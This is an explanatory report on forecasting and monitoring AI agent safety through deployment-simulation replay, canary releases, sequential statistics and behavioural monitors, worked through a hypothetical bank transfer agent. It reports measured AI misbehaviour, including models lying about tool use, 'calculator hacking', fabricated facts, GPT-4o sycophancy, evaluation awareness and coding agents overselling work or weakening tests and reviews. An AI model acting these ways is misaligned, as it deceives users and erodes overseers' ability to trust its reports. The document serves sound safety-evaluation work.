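A conversation with a chatbot also changes course with every reply, but a tester can avoid most of the problem by replaying only one reply. OpenAI does this in a method it calls Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

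1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. Keep each one up to a message from the user and delete everything after it.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour, old or new, and measure how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
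5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

The last step can show that the forecast was wrong, which is unusual among safety evaluations. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including hateful content, inventing facts and lying about tool use. The sample included only users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data, and it excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files.

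Both the forecasts and the outcomes come from the same grader, a GPT-5 model, so a match shows only that the simulation predicted how often the grader would raise a flag.

### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

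The forecasts were also good at predicting whether a problem would grow or shrink. Williams and colleagues compared them with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had previously provoked misbehaviour and that the company uses in launch decisions. Across three launches, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The forecasts got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in seven (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, for which the old and new models both had a failure rate of 0.0% in those tests, so the prompts predicted no change.

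However, an approver can't know in advance which rates will change by that much. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the challenging prompts were right 16 times.

The hardest test compared the simulation with a simple forecast that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall, as it was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories but had a slightly worse average score. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur by chance about two times in three (p = 0.66).

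Part of the reason is that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which makes "no change" a strong forecast. Among the 11 categories that did change by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation was closer in eight. Some individual results for GPT-5.4 show both how useful it can be and how badly it can miss:

| Incidents per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
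|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would nearly disappear, but it tripled. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while assuming GPT-5.2's rate would have been off by a factor of about three.

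An approver should worry more about the direction of the errors than about their typical size. The GPT-5.4 forecast missed by more than a factor of 1.5 in nine of the 20 categories, and it was too low in all nine.

The team registered its first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered a new set on 20 April, a day before any of its members looked at the outcomes. It later found and corrected two mistakes in the comparison figures, both of which had made the simulation look better than it was.

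| Version of the forecasts | p-value against "no change" | p-value against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but with outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, corrected after the team had seen the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts made before OpenAI released the model did not clearly beat either alternative. Williams and colleagues publish all three sets and warn against treating the final 0.047 as confirmation. The evidence that replay forecasts beat existing tests is encouraging, but it comes from one company's models and a few launches.

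### Failures too rare for the sample

OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. That rate happens to equal the upper bound from the invented bank's clean month, and the bank's target is about 36 times stricter. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

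The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a higher detection limit. It would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where the behaviour first appeared, and OpenAI knows of no other new misalignment in the traffic it studied. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues calculate that this rules out new misbehaviour at rates above roughly 0.003%, if the audit never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times. The one past success, with calculator hacking, is weak evidence for that assumption. Even at a rate of 0.003%, the bank's agent would still make about 209 wrong transfers a year.

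### Where the errors came from

A replay forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people send the new model different messages. Williams and colleagues separated these causes after GPT-5.4's release.

They first replayed GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. The messages were the ones its users had sent, so any gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the environment. They then compared these simulated rates with GPT-5.4's simulated rates on GPT-5.2's conversations. The model and the environment were the same in both, so the difference came from the conversations.

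The test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main fault was running the candidate through software other than what serves ChatGPT's users, and has since fixed this. The finding is encouraging for the method because engineers can repair a test environment more easily than they can predict what users will do. In the kidney image case, a detail of the data processing similarly made a working model useless.

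The first of these comparisons takes little enough work that any approver could ask for it. Once the hypothetical bank has an agent in service, it can replay that agent's past requests and check whether the simulated failure rate matches the recorded one. If the agent misdirected ten payments last year and the replay produces fifty, the replay environment needs fixing before the bank uses it to judge a successor.

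Changes in the inputs were less damaging in these launches, but all four models did broadly similar work. Customers who learn that software now reads their payment requests may start writing them differently, and replaying stored requests cannot reveal how. Rates also drifted while a single model was in service. For a typical category, they varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues had sampled conversations from a long period and now think it would have been better to use the most recent ones.

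### Whether the model can tell

Real conversations contain few of the clues that give tests away. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways, using other copies of the model as judges:

| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated deployment | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge, asked directly, calls the conversation a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
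| The model's reasoning mentions that its alignment is being tested | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| The model's reasoning discusses oversight or grading | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The judge mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. When it misclassified real conversations as tests, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

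Replaying real traffic removes much of the doubt about whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. The doubt remains when the model has to use tools, because a replay can't easily supply the real ones.

### Tools that have to be simulated

A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the traffic was recorded. Giving the candidate live tools would be dangerous, because it could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead has another language model generate the tools' outputs.

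Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to an agent based on GPT-5.4. They gave the simulating model four kinds of help:

- The record of the original task, so that an identical call could get an identical reply, including the original failures and lost connections.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands.
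- A searchable store of past tool calls and the replies to them.
- Access to network services that allowed reading but not writing.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same task and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulation had none of the extra help, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. They also checked whether the simulation reproduced the real failure rates, which matters more to an approver. When they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own tasks, its rates of misaligned behaviour were close to the real ones.

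A simulator's reply can be convincing but false. If the hypothetical transfer agent asks whether an account belongs to Harrow Ltd, a simulator that has never seen the account can invent a plausible answer. Every payment that depends on that answer then tests the agent against invented data. For account lookups, the bank would do better to give the agent a read-only copy of its real records. It would then need the simulator only for replies to actions, such as the confirmation that a payment has gone through, and only that part of the test would still be unrealistic.

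*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a more limited approach at Nubank, a digital bank that screens its customer-service agents in simulated conversations before customers meet them. The agents see the same tool descriptions as in live service, but the simulation deliberately doesn't run any tool that would read or change a customer's state. It returns an invented reply in the right format instead. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes. Screening has caught failed tool calls and a faulty set-up that couldn't interpret tool calls, but Nubank still bases its release decisions on results with live customers. Most of the engineering effort went into keeping the formats, logins and examples consistent with the live system.

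### What an outside auditor can do

Developers hold the stored conversations, so an outside auditor normally can't run a replay. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024. They had newer models write the final reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using WildChat, the researchers correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time.

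In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is too imprecise for a numerical limit but good enough to separate common problems from rare ones. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at about the rate seen in real use, even though the original conversations came from older models.

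Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which graders use to judge whether it meant to deceive. Without the reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled for one category, concealing uncertainty.

The method was much less accurate for the kind of work the bank has in mind. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. Two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

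Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing alignment in invented scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this means that ordinary conversations reveal serious misalignment or that both methods mostly detect common, less serious faults. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models, although a different OpenAI judge gave almost the same order.

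Measuring WildChat's accuracy required access to OpenAI's private data for comparison. An auditor of the hypothetical bank would probably have neither a public set of payment requests nor the bank's own records, and would have to ask the bank either to grant access to its records or to run the replay itself under supervision.

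## Canary releases and staged expansion

A canary release is the first time the candidate system's actions take effect, so it can expose faults that replay cannot, such as paying again after a timeout. The system's mistakes can also affect real people, so an approver wants to learn as much as possible from as few actions as possible.

### Running the comparison

*Canarying Releases*, part of Google's published guidance on running reliable services, recommends comparing the part of a service that receives a change (the canary) with the rest (the control). In its example, a faulty release that fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic adds one percentage point to the overall error rate. Limiting the traffic protects most users but makes the fault hard to see in the overall figures, so engineers have to measure the canary and the control separately.

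The control has to run at the same time as the canary. Google warns against replacing the whole system and comparing results before and after, because so much else changes over time. For instance, a Monday release would mean comparing a working day with a weekend.

The invented bank should assign customers to the canary at random and keep them there, rather than assigning each transfer separately. Google points out that a canary's response to one request can change the same client's next request, which may then go to the control. If the canary agent overlooked an invoice and a clerk in the control group paid the reminder, the agent's record would not show the mistake. The drawback of keeping each customer's payments together is that the bank learns less from 50 payments for one customer than from 50 payments for different customers.

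The bank also has to choose its metrics and stopping rules before the first transfer. Google suggests ranking metrics by how well they reveal problems that users would notice, and using no more than about a dozen. The bank might count transfers to the wrong account, transfers of the wrong amount, duplicate payments and money lost, and stop the canary at the first wrong transfer above a set sum.

These measurements can mislead if they cover the wrong period. Google describes a 30-minute canary judged by an hourly error count, so errors from before the canary started are wrongly attributed to the new release. At the bank, a misdirected payment may be discovered only when a supplier complains a month later, so a first week without reported errors is weak evidence that the system is working correctly.

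If the first stage goes well, engineers increase the share in steps. Google advises looking for obvious trouble such as crashes while the canary is small, and leaving subtler measures for larger stages. Each stage must last long enough to include representative traffic, which for the bank means at least one month-end. Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's results. The old version stays ready throughout so engineers can switch back.

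Software can make the comparison automatically. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a Google system that evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day and returns a pass or fail for each. It checks whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control, not whether either is healthy. If the bank's current agent misdirected ten payments a day, an equally bad successor would pass. Google's guidance therefore also recommends absolute limits.

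The system also learns what is normal for each service. Davidovič and Beyer warn that if engineers keep retrying a release with a dangerous fault, the software eventually classifies the fault as normal. The bank could guard against this by requiring an explanation of every failed canary before anyone retries the release.

### What 200 transfers a day can show

In a 1% canary, the hypothetical transfer agent handles 200 transfers a day, or 1,400 a week. If none fails in a week, the zero-failure rule puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 3/1,400, or about 0.2%. At full traffic, a failure rate at that bound would mean about 43 wrong transfers a day.

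The week is more useful for catching serious faults. An agent that failed once in 50 transfers would have a 98% chance of making a mistake on the first day. Smaller changes are much harder to detect. If the old system fails once in 1,000 transfers and the new one fails twice as often, the new one would still have a 23% chance of finishing the week with one failure or none.

To detect a rise from a failure rate of p₁ to p₂ with two groups of equal size, the number of transfers needed in each group is approximately

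n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, counting differences in either direction. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. For a rise from 1 to 2 failures per 1,000, n is about 23,500. At 200 transfers a day in each group, the test would take nearly four months.

By then, an agent with the doubled failure rate would have misdirected about 47 real payments, compared with about 23 in the control group. Raising the canary's share to 10% would cut the test to 12 days, but the agent would still misdirect about 47 payments. A larger control group would reduce that number. If the bank knows the old failure rate almost exactly from the other 19,800 transfers a day, about 12,000 canary transfers are enough, which takes two months at the original share and roughly halves the number of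 misdirected payments.

These comparisons are far too small to test the bank's target of one wrong transfer a year. Detecting a rise from one a year to two would require about 172 million transfers in each group. Collecting them would take around 2,350 years with a 1% canary, or 47 years with all the traffic split evenly.

### Looking at the results every day

The bank's staff would check the results before the four months were over. Suppose they run an ordinary 5% significance test every morning and stop the canary at the first significant difference. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but they run more than a hundred tests, and one false alarm is enough to stop the canary. The overall chance of a false alarm is therefore well above 5%.

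Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) note in *Always Valid Inference* that someone who keeps testing indefinitely in this way is certain to get a false alarm eventually. In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), which concerns survey experiments, an ordinary test repeated after every ten respondents found a non-existent effect in about 35% of simulated runs by the 2,500th respondent. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) ran two ordinary tests after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 in each group. In 100 simulations with no real difference between the groups, one test raised 64 false alarms and the other 57.

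Lindon and colleagues had seen developers at Netflix, where they work, check canaries repeatedly in this way. False alarms send engineers looking for faults that don't exist and make people stop trusting the canary. Stopping early because the results look good is at least as dangerous, since it makes approving a bad system more likely.

A sequential test remains valid however often anyone looks. One way to build such a test is to treat it as a bet against the agent. Suppose the old failure rate is known to be 1 in 1,000, and the bank starts with an imaginary stake of £1. Each failure doubles the stake, and each correct transfer multiplies it by 0.998/0.999, a loss of about 0.1%. If the canary fails at the old rate, the bet is fair, because on average the stake stays the same:

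0.001 × 2 + 0.999 × (0.998 / 0.999) = 1

In a fair game, the stake has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. The bank can therefore check the stake after every transfer and stop the canary if it reaches £20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm however long the test runs. On average, the stake would reach £20 in about six weeks if the failure rate doubled and in about three days if it rose tenfold.

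This bet works best if the bank guesses the size of the rise correctly. Johari and colleagues use a test that has the same threshold but averages over many possible sizes, so the tester doesn't have to choose one.

The old failure rate may also vary, for example because month-end invoices are harder. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) presents a sequential test for canaries that allows for this by comparing counts of events between groups. If a 1% canary is no worse than the control, about 1% of all failures should come from it on both busy and quiet days.

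Sequential intervals let a tester look at the results at any time, but they are less sensitive than ordinary intervals. In the survey study's reanalysis of an experiment with 18,021 respondents, 24 of 27 effects were distinguishable from zero with ordinary intervals and 20 with sequential ones, including the strongest effects. The advantage of sequential intervals is that a tester can stop early when an effect is large. In the study's simulations, when the effect was 25% larger than planned for, stopping early reduced the sample by more than 20% on average.

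Heavy traffic lets Netflix detect a bad release quickly. Lindon and colleagues describe a test there that took about 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and 65 seconds to detect a slower start to playback. The previous method would have taken 30 minutes or more. They also added a rule that stops the test when any remaining difference is too small to matter, since the test of a good release might otherwise never end.

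Their test compares whole distributions rather than averages, since two versions can have the same average delay while one makes more users wait a very long time. The bank has a similar concern, because an agent that loses £10,000 in one transfer is worse for the victim than one that loses £10 in each of a thousand transfers. Very rare events are still hard to detect this way. Concluding that two distributions nowhere differ by more than 0.1 percentage points takes about 35 million observations in each group, even under the simpler formula for a single look.

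### Two releases that got through

Staged releases miss some faults because nobody measures the affected behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review.

Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing them with the rest. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. By these measures, people liked the new model. Offline test results were generally good too, but none of the tests used for release decisions measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released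 it.

The A/B test failed because of its metric. A flattering answer is likely to get a thumbs-up, and the update had also added users' ratings to the signals that trained the model, so the test partly measured how well the model had learned to win approval. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even 1% of them would have been five million users. A sample that large would only have shown more precisely that people liked the model.

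The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. The company has since said it will block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good.

Anthropic's bugs of August and September 2025 show a different weakness, which is that a later change can make a rare fault much more common. Anthropic normally deploys changes to small canary groups first, although its postmortem does not report how each of the three bugs appeared in those groups. On 5 August, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread requests across its servers made the error far more common, and it affected 16% of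 requests in the worst hour.

Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An overall average was also a poor way to detect this fault. If the misrouted requests had succeeded ten percentage points less often, the average would at first have fallen by only 0.08 points, while scores from identical runs of a coding benchmark can differ by several points. Comparing results by server type would have given a much clearer signal. But the company had no clear way to connect users' complaints to particular changes, and the three bugs produced different symptoms on different hardware.

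The routing error also shows why a canary result can become outdated. A fault that is harmless enough at 0.8% of traffic can become serious when somebody changes another part of the system. In this case, the change was to how requests were distributed, which engineers might not think of as a change to the model.

Similar problems recurred in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding agent to three changes made in March and April. Each affected different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a general decline. One bug repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning from a session. Code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff did not catch it, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Google's rule of running one canary at a time is meant to prevent this kind of interference.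 Anthropic has promised longer trial periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the agent less capable.

### Starting from a partial belief

A canary alone can't establish that the invented bank's agent meets its target, so an approver will want to count earlier evidence too. Bayesian inference is one way to do this. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible failure rate seemed before the canary, and updates it with the canary's results.

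Few people can honestly specify a whole distribution. An assessor might be able to defend the statement "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this value", but any specific distribution consistent with that statement adds assumptions nobody has justified. Data with many failures would soon outweigh those assumptions, but when no failures have been observed, the assumptions can determine the conclusion.

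*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then reports the result from the least favourable of all the prior distributions consistent with those beliefs.

Suppose the assessor is confident to degree θ that the failure rate is at most ε, a demanding engineering goal, and wants to show that it is at most p, a looser limit. After n actions without a failure, the least favourable prior puts all of the assessor's confidence exactly at ε and all of the doubt just above p. A system just above the limit is the bad system that is hardest to tell from a good one. The confidence that the failure rate is at most p is then

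θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For autonomous vehicles, this formula gives the earlier figures of 69 million miles if the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver, and 476 million miles if the assessor is only 10% confident. The zero-failure rule requires 275 million. For the bank's target, the same two levels of confidence would require about nine months and just over five years of clean transfers at full traffic, compared with three years under the zero-failure rule. An assessor who starts out less than about 49% confident needs more evidence than the zero-failure rule requires.

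The saving is justified only if the bank has good grounds for its prior belief. To cut three years to nine months, it would have to be 90% confident in advance that its agent makes at most one wrong transfer in a century. Offline tests of a language model could hardly support that much confidence. A more promising source, suggested by Zhao and colleagues, is a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means. A short program that blocks payments to unknown accounts might justify strong confidence that the agent won't send money to them, but not that it will send the right amounts elsewhere.

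A single death greatly increases the mileage needed. For a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, an assessor with 90% prior confidence would need about 186 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, Zhao and colleagues' calculation requires 3.88 billion miles. The increase is so large because the stated beliefs allow a good car to be almost perfect. A death would be nearly impossible for such a car, so seeing one makes a bad car much more likely.

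The least favourable prior also depends on the question, so an assessor has to work it out again for each one. Zhao and colleagues warn that a prior chosen to be pessimistic about whether a failure rate meets a limit can be too optimistic for predicting the average failure rate.

### Letting each stage justify the next

An approver deciding whether to expand a canary needs enough confidence for the next stage only, not confidence that the agent will be safe for years. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this reasoning for airliners. An aircraft type might make about 1,000 test flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 family had already made more than 62 million flights. Testing could not support a prediction over an aircraft type's whole life, but it might support one for the first six months of a small fleet. If those months are safe, they help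 to justify the next six months with a larger fleet.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini formalised staged expansion as "confidence bootstrapping" in 2022. The method uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate a lower limit on the chance of failure-free operation over a fixed future period (summarised in Salako and Muhammad, 2026, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*). The developer expands deployment only as that limit allows.

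To apply the method to the invented bank, suppose earlier tests and replay make the bank 90% confident that its agent meets the target of one wrong transfer a year. The table gives the lowest chance, consistent with this belief, that the agent gets through the next week without a wrong transfer.

| Share of traffic next week | Transfers | With no canary evidence | After one clean week at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
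| 1% | 1,400 | 90.0% | 97.3% |
| 10% | 14,000 | 89.8% | 92.5% |
| 100% | 140,000 | 88.3% | 88.8% |

A week without failures at 1% of traffic is good evidence for running another week at 1%, but it adds almost nothing to the case for going straight to full traffic. An agent that fails once in 10,000 transfers could easily complete that week's 1,400 transfers without a failure, then fail about 14 times in a week at full traffic.

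The bank could instead keep the first week's share of traffic for a second week and then double it every week. It would reach full traffic in the ninth week, and would never plan more transfers for a week than the agent had already made without a failure. From the second week on, the chance of a week without a failure would be about 96% or better if all the earlier weeks had also had none.

With staged expansion, the bank will probably discover a bad agent while it handles few payments, though the agent itself doesn't get any better. This depends on finding mistakes before the next expansion, so weekly steps are too fast if suppliers take a month to complain. Over the whole nine weeks, the chance of at least one wrong transfer could still be about 14%. Most of that comes from the bank's initial 10% doubt about the agent, and the rest from the roughly 4% chance that an agent exactly on target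 would make a mistake in about 319,000 transfers.

The 97.3% also depends more on the bank's initial belief than on the canary. The simple argument that Littlewood cites would give a second clean week only a 50% chance. An approver who doubts the 90% should recalculate the table with a lower figure.

### Incomplete records and new conditions

These calculations assume that the bank records its results accurately and that conditions stay the same. Two papers from August 2026 examine what happens when these assumptions are wrong.

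Salako and Muhammad consider an autonomous vehicle's safety monitor, which can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. Some logs record that a failure occurred but not its type. The missing detail doesn't affect the amount of evidence needed while there are no failures, but it can affect it greatly after just one. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct classifications and then fails once. To restore 95% confidence, an assessor who accounts for the type of failure needs about 10 trillion more correct classifications, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who ignores it.

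A cautious assessor should distinguish between a monitor's two kinds of mistake, missing a danger and intervening unnecessarily. A good monitor might sometimes intervene unnecessarily but almost never miss a danger, in which case one missed danger would be strong evidence that the monitor isn't good. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor never makes one of these kinds of mistake, then after one such mistake no amount of later success restores the assessor's confidence.

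When a failure's type is unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest. The hypothetical bank can avoid this by recording whether each failure was a wrong account, a wrong amount or a duplicate payment. Salako and Muhammad also assume that the failures have been correctly identified, which the bank can't take for granted either.

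*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that has driven safely in a city through autumn and winter. The car will stay the same while its conditions change, and the assessor wants to know how far its record supports a claim about spring and summer. Difficult situations make up 14% of the winter driving and 9% of the summer driving, and the paper uses this difference to justify 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous.

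Even with that favourable comparison, 1,000 clean scenarios from winter replace only about 120 from summer. With 200 clean summer scenarios, the winter record raises the assessor's confidence from 84.4% to about 89.9%, and more winter driving would add little. The exact figures depend on the chosen beliefs, but old evidence still counts in part, whereas the two common practices are to count it in full or throw it away.

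If the bank extended its agent from domestic to foreign payments, it would struggle to argue that the foreign payments are no riskier, because they involve more currencies, formats and intermediary banks. Without that argument, this method gives the bank little reason to count the agent's domestic record as evidence that it would handle foreign payments safely.

### When evidence about an old model counts for a new one

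A software update raises the same question, but two language models are harder to compare than two seasons. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much more testing a new version of a vehicle needs after the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. The answer depends on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse. The last column applies the same beliefs to the invented bank after nine clean months with its old agent.

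| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles for the vehicle | Further clean time for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None |
| 99% | 19 million | About two and a half months |
| 80% | 170 million | Almost two years |

The last row requires more than the 69 million miles needed to test a new vehicle from scratch because it starts from a weaker belief. The 69-million-mile test relies on 90% confidence that the vehicle being tested meets the engineering goal. For the updated version, the assessor has replaced that belief with a weaker one about how it compares with its predecessor. If the bank has good independent reasons to trust the new version, it should include them as well.

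A longer record for the old version doesn't always reduce the testing a new version needs. Beyond a certain point, a longer record of success is evidence that the old version was exceptionally safe, so the new version could more easily be worse. In Zhao and colleagues' example with 80% confidence, the further testing required first falls as the old record grows and then rises without limit.

For a language-model agent, 99% confidence that an update is no worse would be hard to justify. In OpenAI's replay study, lying about tools roughly tripled from GPT-5.2 to the newer GPT-5.4. Even a small edit can have unexpected effects. One of the changes behind the Claude Code complaints was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and saw no decline. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, and performance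 fell by 3% on one of them.

The bank can replace some of this guesswork with a direct comparison. It can replay the same stored requests through both versions and count how often they would make different transfers. The new version can fail only where the old one also fails or where the two disagree, so

failure rate of new version ≤ failure rate of old version + disagreement rate

Suppose both versions made identical transfers on all of last year's 7.3 million requests. If those requests were independent and resembled future ones, then at 95% confidence the versions would disagree on at most about 3 in 7.3 million requests, and the update would add at most about three wrong transfers a year to the old version's total. Nobody would have to grade the matching transfers, because the old version's record already includes any errors in them.

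The two versions will sometimes disagree, and so will two runs of the old version. If the versions disagreed on one request in 1,000, clerks would have to review 7,300 of the 7.3 million cases. Each disagreement in which the new version is right counts in its favour. If it is wrong in most of them, the bank learns, without sending any money, that the old version's record doesn't carry over to the new one. The bank would still need a small canary release afterwards, because some faults appear only when the payments are real.

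## Behavioural monitoring

Once the invented bank is making real payments, it can learn from a mistake only if somebody notices it, which is the purpose of behavioural monitoring. The monitor might be a set of rules, a language model that compares each payment with its invoice, or a clerk who checks a sample. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* reports that large AI developers use models to read records of what agents did and flag suspicious activity, then human reviewers to judge the flagged cases and decide how to respond.

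### Three uses of a monitor

The bank could use a monitor to measure the agent's failure rate during a trial, to detect a change after release, or to stop harm in progress. A monitor that works well for one of these may be useless for another.

| Use | What the monitor needs | Delay it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring a failure rate during a trial | Known error rates and a representative sample of the agent's work | Weeks, if the results arrive before the decision |
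| Detecting change after release | Steady error rates and a baseline for comparison | Hours or days, depending on how fast harm builds up |
| Stopping harm in progress | Good detection of severe failures, few enough alarms for people to answer, and a way to halt the agent | Seconds or minutes |

A monitor that misses half of all failures will still show when failures double, as long as it keeps missing half. But it will understate the failure rate in a trial, and the bank can correct for this only if it knows what share the monitor misses.

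Only the measured failure rate bears directly on the approval decision, because approval means accepting a claim about that rate. Monitoring after release hasn't started when the approver decides, so the bank can only promise that it will catch failures. That promise is useful only if the bank states how quickly it will notice a fault and how many transfers the agent will make before somebody stops it. The approver can ask for evidence on both points.

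A trial can also reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The company saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed, so it paused access and built evaluations based on what it had learned.

### Measuring a rate in real use

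*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports how often coding agents misbehaved in about 8,600 real sessions, some from a public dataset and the rest from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce. A language model judged each session for overselling, which meant presenting work as more complete or better checked than it was, and for monitor evasion, which meant weakening tests or reviews without the user's permission. The model followed a written procedure that the researchers had refined by checking individual sessions. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as damage that would be hard to reverse.

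| Severe cases | Public sessions | Transluce's sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

Given the number of public sessions, the 1.9% rate has a sampling margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points, which doesn't account for the judge's mistakes. The gap between the two columns is much larger than that, so an approver who used the public rate to estimate the rate among Transluce's engineers would have overestimated it many times over. The results also can't show which model behaves best, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

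### Checking the monitor

An approver needs to know what share of failures the monitor catches, how often it flags correct transfers, and how long it takes. The bank can measure the share caught by planting failures in the records the monitor reads, as it would to test a grader. If the monitor flags 240 of 300 planted failures, its detection rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points.

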